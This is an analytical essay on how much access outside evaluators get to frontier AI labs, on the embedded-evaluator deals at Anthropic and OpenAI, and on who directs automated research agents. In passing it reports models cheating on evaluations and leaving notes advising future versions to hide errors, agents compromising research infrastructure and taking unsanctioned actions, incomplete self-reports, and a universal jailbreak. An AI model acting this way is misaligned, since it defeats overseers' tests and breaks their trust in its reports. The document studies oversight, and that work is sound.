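In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues addressed an earlier version of this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which proposed two protections for people who test AI models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed rules on avoiding harm and disclosing what they found. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also not suspend those researchers' accounts for requests that looked like abuse. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, the paper suggested that universities or non-profits decide who qualified, or that companies offer an independent appeal.

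Supporters also asked the US government for an exemption from the copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office had found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, not from that law. Researchers' protection therefore still depended largely on each company's policy.

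The 2024 proposal would help less with the restrictions of 2026. Anthropic did not need to sue anyone or close an account to keep Fable from doing frontier model development, and a promise not to punish researchers doesn't oblige a company to provide its best model. The proposal's idea of independent vetting is more useful now than its legal promise. A university consortium could certify alignment groups, and companies could then exempt those groups from the filter on AI development while keeping the filters on biology and hacking. They could log the exempted requests to check for abuse, and a group that published unwelcome results would not have to ask the company it had criticised to renew its access.

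## How far outside evaluators are let into the companies

Some outside organisations have more access to frontier models than any customer. They work under agreements with the developers, mostly testing models shortly before release, and in 2026 a few began working inside the companies' offices. One of them is METR, the non-profit that estimated how much faster research goes inside Anthropic. Such access matters especially for automated research, because a company's research agents run on its own computers and often use unreleased models, so customers never see them.

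### What each level of access allows

An evaluator who has only the public interface can show that a model does something harmful with a single example, but showing that it can't is much harder. If the model declines to help with a cyberattack, it may lack the skill, or a safeguard may have stopped it. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If an agent sabotages its work in one session out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 sessions has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), while a company with records of a million sessions has about 100 cases.

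An evaluator who can test a model without safeguards can separate what the model is able to do from what it refuses to do. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, which both funds research and tests models, received versions of OpenAI's models with some safeguards lifted. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI also showed the institute internal policies and let it read some models' reasoning, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Testing a version without safeguards shows roughly what a skilled attacker could get the model to do, but the evaluator also has to test the safeguards to find out how easily an attacker could get past them.

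Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies usually show customers only a summary. In the raw text, an evaluator may find that a model noticed it was in a test or planned to cheat. But a model doesn't write everything down. For example, probes of Mythos Preview's network picked up signs that it had recognised a test far more often than it mentioned being tested.

METR (2026) had all of these kinds of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software, and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained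 the expected answer. The result therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating.

METR could document the cheating with this access. To find out why the model cheated so often, an evaluator would also want checkpoints and training data, which can show when a habit began and whether the model was rewarded for it. Training records may also reveal faults that tests of the finished model miss. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user. An evaluator with only the final model would have had little chance of finding these notes.

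An evaluator needs access to source code, internal documents and staff to learn how a company uses its models and whether it follows its own rules. METR had some of this access when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic shared existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

Claims about automated research are especially hard for outsiders to check without such material. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a section on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research skill, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it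 did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. METR (2026) published both its original review and the update, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, and listed the differences in an appendix so that readers can see how its opinion changed.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That the product does something harmful, or that its safeguards fail | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
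| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing stops it | How well the safeguards work |
| Raw reasoning | What the model wrote on the way to its answer | What it did not write down |
| Checkpoints and training data | When a fault appeared and whether training rewarded it | Whether staff noticed it and what they did |
| Source code, documents and staff | Whether the company does what it says | Whatever the company kept out of view |

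Even good access is of limited use if the company later changes the model or its safeguards. After six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the model's safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem, and that in its own tests the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

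The institute could therefore conclude that an earlier set of safeguards had failed, but not that the new set worked. It could still test the public version after release, but by then attackers could too. Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepted that the new safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning accounts. He objected that the public had to rely on OpenAI's own assurance. A company could avoid this problem by finalizing the configuration a week or two before launch and letting the evaluator repeat the test in that time.

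### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried out deeper access at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misaligned behaviour. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

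METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes. The monitoring has also changed since the two groups tested it. They assessed it as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI expanded it while they were there.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. On 22 October the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the two groups said they had not designed the pilot to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system.

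It is reasonable to keep the long report private, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitor could help an attacker, or an agent that came across it. That doesn't justify preventing evaluators from saying that something was redacted. A reader of the summary can't tell whether it leaves out only technical details or also an important conclusion.

A METR employee had already spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, in an exercise METR published in March. Such visits involve few people and last only weeks. The OpenAI pilot lasted 16 working days, so two people had at most 32 person-days to examine a system that monitors a large company's agents.

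METR and Redwood again needed more time than planned when they investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, instead of the two they had expected. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI left the gaps on purpose. But evaluators who visited only once, or who knew less about how such records should look, might have based their findings on the incomplete set.

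### The September pledges and Anthropic's arrangement

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this without waiting for others. The embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the processes that train them. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI on the same day, 12 September.

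Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic says it has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Otherwise, Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

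METR may publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then state publicly whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Only METR has this level of access so far. Anthropic has set up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and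 has held early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

Another difference is that METR has only six evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some things unreviewed. Anthropic counted roughly 30,000 agents at work in August, or about 5,000 per evaluator. The evaluators can't follow the agents'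 work directly and will have to rely on samples and Anthropic's monitoring. But their broad access lets them choose where to look, and Krell still preferred the arrangement to none.

Other companies have let evaluators in for shorter exercises. In February and March 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Every published evaluation could include such a statement, since it reveals no secrets and gives readers a reason to trust the text that remains.

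Amodei wants to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes them among five principles for legislation.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November for a first phase of "embedded" assessments. ITPro reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent assessments. thezvi, who went through the terms one by one, writes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September.

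| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within that one run |
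| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Outside evaluators get much more access than customers do, including to unreleased models and training records. METR's evaluation could be particularly informative because METR will see checkpoints, records of what the model did in training, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors, so it can compare what the model did with what the monitors flagged.

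But the scope is narrower than pledged in September. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed assessment is less expansive. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two have agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first task in Amodei's description of the job.

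Amodei had proposed ongoing access, but Apollo has four months and Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. Apollo's six people still have about 16 times as much working time as the two people in the three-week summer pilot.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo published its terms in enough detail to show how such an agreement works. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
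- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, the company could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will see relevant code and data, the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and rewards, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. It can also run its own queries on checkpoints. OpenAI may limit this access to agreed claims, models and periods, and may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, would create a security risk or would expose its intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything just because it could look bad.

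The access suits the claims fairly well. An evaluator can investigate the first claim by comparing rewards with behaviour at successive checkpoints. The third is harder to investigate, because a single hidden attempt in any internal session would make it false, and Apollo will see only certain models and periods. If Apollo finds no attempt there, it can report how much it examined, but it can't rule out an attempt elsewhere.

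Apollo may talk only to authorised OpenAI employees. OpenAI selects them, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, as WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It will also list the questions it could not assess.

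Another rule covers what employees say. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless it confirms it independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is sensible because a remark over lunch may be wrong, and a published claim should have firmer support. But OpenAI decides whether to vouch for such a claim, and it has the most to lose from it. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, readers can't tell from the refusal whether the matter was trivial or serious. Apollo can also seek independent confirmation, but that depends on access to records that OpenAI may withhold.

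### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said none of them has access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. She thinks conversations with employees are important because they "help you find your blind spots". A year earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessment also helps protect against blind spots.

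Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were also critical. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and thezvi reports that the stated reason for firing them was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the evaluators' technical contact. He called Altman's promise of continued, employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

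The three are in a dispute with their former employer, but others can check their main point against the published terms. thezvi also worries that the firings, justified or not, could discourage remaining staff from speaking openly to assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can use the attestation process for things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

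The agreements do not give evaluators ordinary employee access, since an employee can message colleagues without asking who is on a list. A narrow assessment can still be more conclusive than a broad one. Six people who spend four months on four precise claims may be able to show that one of them is false. If they tried to cover a whole company, they might find problems only in the places they had time to reach. The weakness of the narrow design is that OpenAI helped choose the questions. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is better suited to finding a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

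OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase, so its next agreements will show whether it is moving towards the September promise. Apollo's four months will end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest.

### Trade secrets, security and independence

Companies and evaluators disagree mainly because the same information can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. For example, the way a company rewards its models during training may be part of its advantage over rivals and also the reason a model learned to cheat. An evaluator who can't describe the reward has to ask readers to accept the conclusion without the evidence.

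Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. It says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. The METR team is also separated from METR's other staff, so even colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects can't see its material (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

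Reuters reported in October that companies and evaluators were discussing two other precautions. Company employees could observe the evaluators as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but an employee may be less candid about a manager's decision with an observer in the room. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would make it harder to compare the companies, and an evaluator with access to only one would have more reason to please that company.

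Some of the secrecy protects the public rather than the company, because the more an outsider publishes about how a safeguard works, the easier it may become to defeat. Government testers face this problem too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. Early access had helped its experts understand how the system was built. They first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker but later found otherwise. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the reports, according to TMCnet, and could then describe them publicly. In a case like this, the details can be published once the company has fixed the flaw, so they don't need to be permanently redacted.

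Control over publication has been the most disputed point. Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October.

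Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI's earlier terms were stricter. In June, its communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions independently.

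A company can also influence a report without editing it, because evaluators want to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood said that their drafting and redaction decisions in the Hugging Face investigation had taken account of the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

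This is a reasonable concern, since a company that regrets one investigation may not allow another. But because access was voluntary, the evaluators softened, or at least considered softening, how they presented an incident. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR has proposed that companies also let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and describe the limits on their access. Private interviews would help most with candour, because the company could protect its secrets when the evaluator publishes, without listening in on the interview.

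### Who pays the evaluator and who supplies the compute

METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. But it accepts free access and tokens from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no stake in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

The tokens may be worth a lot. If six evaluators used as much inference as OpenAI's median researcher did in August, about $600 a day, the cost over 250 working days would be $900,000 at API prices. At the 90th percentile's $7,000 a day, it would be $10.5 million. A non-profit could perhaps pay the first sum but would struggle with the second. If it also uses the free tokens for other research, it could therefore lose a valuable benefit by falling out with the company, even though no money changes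 hands.

OpenAI will also supply Apollo and Transluce with the compute for their tests. Evaluators of unreleased models have no real alternative, because they can't buy access elsewhere and the company won't let copies leave its computers. An evaluator could still ask for a fixed compute allowance in advance, which the company could not reduce after the first unwelcome results.

Evaluators who use the company's own model to read through training records depend on the company in another way. If the model had learned to hide faults, it might overlook the same faults in the records. An evaluator could reduce this risk by running some of the analysis on another developer's model or an open-weight model, but would have to do so inside the company's network to protect the data.

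Outside evaluators have differing ties to AI companies. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Redwood gets some of its funding from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic, so a sceptic at OpenAI could suspect Redwood of bias against OpenAI. Disclosing such ties lets readers take them into account, and OpenAI has said that assessors should disclose conflicts of interest.

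Governments can fund evaluators, as the UK does with its AI Security Institute, so that the evaluators don't depend on the companies for money. But OpenAI still decided when to give the institute GPT-5.5 and when to release the model, and the institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards before the release.

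## Who directs the automated researchers

A company that uses research agents has to decide which questions they study, which runs get compute, what the agents may do without asking, and who can stop them. It can hand one of these decisions to the agents and keep the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people remain in charge, but their posts on automated research describe how much work the agents do in more detail than who directs them.

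### Four decisions

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people "still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This fits its usage data, in which high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text that its coding agents wrote. But a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so agents may have influenced plans more than that fraction suggests. The post doesn't say which people set the priorities, or whether a safety team can add a question that other teams would rather not study.

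METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control there and used the models mostly as research assistants.

Decisions about compute happen at several levels. OpenAI's leadership set the Superalignment team's budget every quarter, and the September post says people decide whether to scale up a system. Smaller shifts seem to happen without a decision by leadership. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI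 mentions anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for the compute.

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company's plans. That gives one identifiable person a say over the largest runs. The sign-off presumably doesn't apply to the small experiments that agents run by the hundred.

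Much less is public about what agents may do on their own. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents could choose their methods, but a monitoring model had to approve the code before any training. In everyday work at OpenAI, researchers give agents whole steps of a project, including launching training runs. The September post doesn't list which actions need a person's approval.

Agents also do things they have no permission to do. Freedom Bunker reports that the UK AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Agents therefore need to be monitored even when there are limits on what they may do. They also need to be monitored when the person directing them relies on their reports. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra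 to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can stop work. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

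In these cases the company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Outsiders can disagree with such decisions but can't overrule them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who leads much of its safety work, promised an analysis of where the company stands against the policy, but Anthropic will write that analysis itself.

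### How much the companies delegate

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research and development by how large a part Claude plays in it. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. The share of work at this level rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, repeats these figures.

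Anthropic used its own models to assign the grades. These models may overrate a Claude agent's contribution, though a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

A larger problem is that Claude's share can grow without people giving up anything they used to do. If people lead 100 projects and Claude starts leading 35 more that nobody would have had time for, its share is 26 percent (35 / 135), but people still lead the same 100. The index also doesn't separate the four decisions, because an agent can lead a project even when a person set its question, budget and limits.

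METR's findings suggest that most of the benefit so far comes from AI assisting researchers. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Staff told METR that this came mainly from AI helping researchers, not from fully autonomous work, but METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

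Employees who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. This is hard to square with research going only twice as fast. Both figures could be right if about 45 percent of the research process, such as waiting for experiments to finish, still ran at the old speed:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2

But employees may also have overestimated their gains. The figure came from informal polls and interviews, which METR found hard to interpret.

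OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced on 6 September that it had done so. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, which means that people choose the tasks. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

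In the first seven months of 2026, over half of agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how often agents complete tasks without help. The estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are not directly comparable with the September figure, which covered only successful tasks. For example, if 70 of 100 tasks succeeded and people helped with 35 of those, half of the successes would have needed help, but agents would have completed 35 percent of all tasks alone.

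The results varied widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, has some of the rates in the table.

| Task | Share agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
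| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents were most reliable at watching and explaining, where a mistake often does little harm if a person reads the answer. They failed about two-thirds of the time at launching a training run, which commits compute. A company that delegated based on these rates would let agents watch most runs but require a person's approval to start them.

OpenAI warns that the increase in success rates since March may not come only from better models, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned which tasks suit agents, success rates would have risen even with the same model. But if they began delegating harder tasks, the rates would understate how much the models improved.

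The November post also covered who had the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the post, pretraining researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

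These recollections come from people with a stake in their own ideas, and it is hard to work out after a conversation who contributed what. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone scaled it up. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that people must work hard to correct.

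As the volume of agent work grows, people have less time to supervise each hour of it. In May, agents did half an eight-hour workday of work per researcher per calendar day. By October, they did 5.7 workdays, or about 40 a week. A researcher who spent a full 40-hour week supervising would have about one hour for every eight hours of agent work. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of inference a day at list prices in October, four times as much as in mid-August.

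### The 14-day waiting period

Amodei proposed a speed limit on this process in his November essay. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic has started with a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt.

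Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. According to Freedom Bunker, he wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

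The wait slows research by less than its length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model:

days lost = length of wait × (1 − pace with old model / pace with new model)

Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as without AI, and 2.2 times as fast with the new one. A 14-day wait then sets research back 1.3 days, and a 90-day wait sets it back about eight. If the new model instead doubled the pace that the old one allowed, the same waits would set research back 7 and 45 days. The comparison with a control rod is a good one because the rule has little effect while each model speeds up research only slightly, but a much larger effect if the feedback becomes strong. These figures assume that the company would otherwise have used the new model from the day its training ended.

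The rule would also limit how many generations of models could build on one another in a year. If each model had to wait 14 days before helping with the next, there could be at most 26 generations, compared with only four to six if the wait were 60 to 90 days. Twenty-six generations a year would be far too many for people to study properly, so Anthropic's present rule offers little protection against a very fast feedback loop.

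METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October, or about one every six weeks. If Anthropic kept that pace and each model counted as advancing the frontier, capabilities researchers would be without the newest model a third of the time under the 14-day rule. Under a 60-day rule, they would never have it, because Anthropic would finish the next model before the wait for the last one ended. Alignment researchers would have the newest model, an advantage they rarely get over capabilities researchers.

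When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, researchers moved most of the affected compute to other models within a week. The figures cover reinforcement learning, not the use of research agents, but the incentive is the same. This suggests that a waiting period would change which model does the work without reducing the amount of compute used.

### What counts as safety work

The exemption depends on someone classifying each project, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic does this itself. Amodei's essay says that an evaluator could judge which projects qualify, but Tech Trenches adds that the essay doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes such a log.

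Teams have a reason to be generous in classifying projects as safety work, because researchers on those projects get the best model immediately, while those on capabilities projects have to wait. The company also benefits, because a generous definition lets more of its work continue and raises the share of research it can report as safety. This can happen without anyone lying, since many projects have some safety benefit that a researcher who wants the new model can easily emphasise.

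A project to train agents to admit when an experiment has failed is alignment research by almost any definition, since it makes agents more honest with the people who direct them. It would also speed up capabilities research, because researchers would waste less compute on false results. If Anthropic classified projects by purpose, the team could start at once. If it used the rule from its compute figures, which counts work that serves both aims equally as capabilities work, the team would only need to argue that the project helps safety slightly more than capabilities.

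Dean and Larsen's stricter rule counts anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, so this project would have to wait. The rule suits a short waiting period better than a compute budget, because the project would lose only the newest model's help for two weeks and could use the previous model in the meantime. A 90-day wait would be more than six times as long, so a law on Amodei's terms would need a more careful definition than Anthropic's own rule does, and would create more pressure to stretch that definition.

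Even correctly labeled safety work can produce results that help other projects. An agent working on a safety experiment might write a faster training program and save it where everyone can use it. It might also generate data that improves the next model's reasoning. To keep the exemption narrow, a company would also have to withhold such code and data from capabilities teams until the wait ended.

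An auditor could look for relabelling by comparing the two weeks after a new model with the weeks before. If safety's share of the compute for AI-run research at Anthropic jumped from July's 12 percent to 30 percent after each new model and fell back two weeks later, the auditor would have reason to read the projects behind the increase. Some of the increase would be innocent, since safety researchers would hurry to use a model they had to themselves. The auditor would need a log of which model each job used, which would also settle most doubts about whether the company had observed the 14-day period.

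Amodei wants the law to require risk reports, but Zvi doesn't see how to specify them so that a determined company would find them hard to game. The same problem applies to project labels, which are shorter and far more numerous than risk reports.

### Objections to the speed limit

Critics disagree about whether the rule is too weak or too strong. Tech Trenches argues that it is too weak, citing Amodei's own statement in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Amodei was arguing for a law, but the present rule is also self-regulation, since Anthropic wrote it and can change it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to examine how the company applies the rule, but nothing in the rule as reported requires them to.

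The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is also open to criticism. If Amodei thinks the longer wait is necessary, Anthropic could adopt it now. Competition is the obvious explanation, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage that a law would not. But by the earlier estimate, a 90-day wait sets research back about eight days when a new model speeds it up by a tenth. Anthropic could accept that delay, and has already accepted a six-week delay to pretraining.

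Some critics doubt Anthropic's motive for the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in October, as a risk to investors, before Amodei presented it in November as a safety measure. The blog's author admits he can't prove that anyone planned the timing. The delay would work equally well or badly whatever the reason for it, so this objection matters mainly to readers who have only Anthropic's word that it is following the rule.

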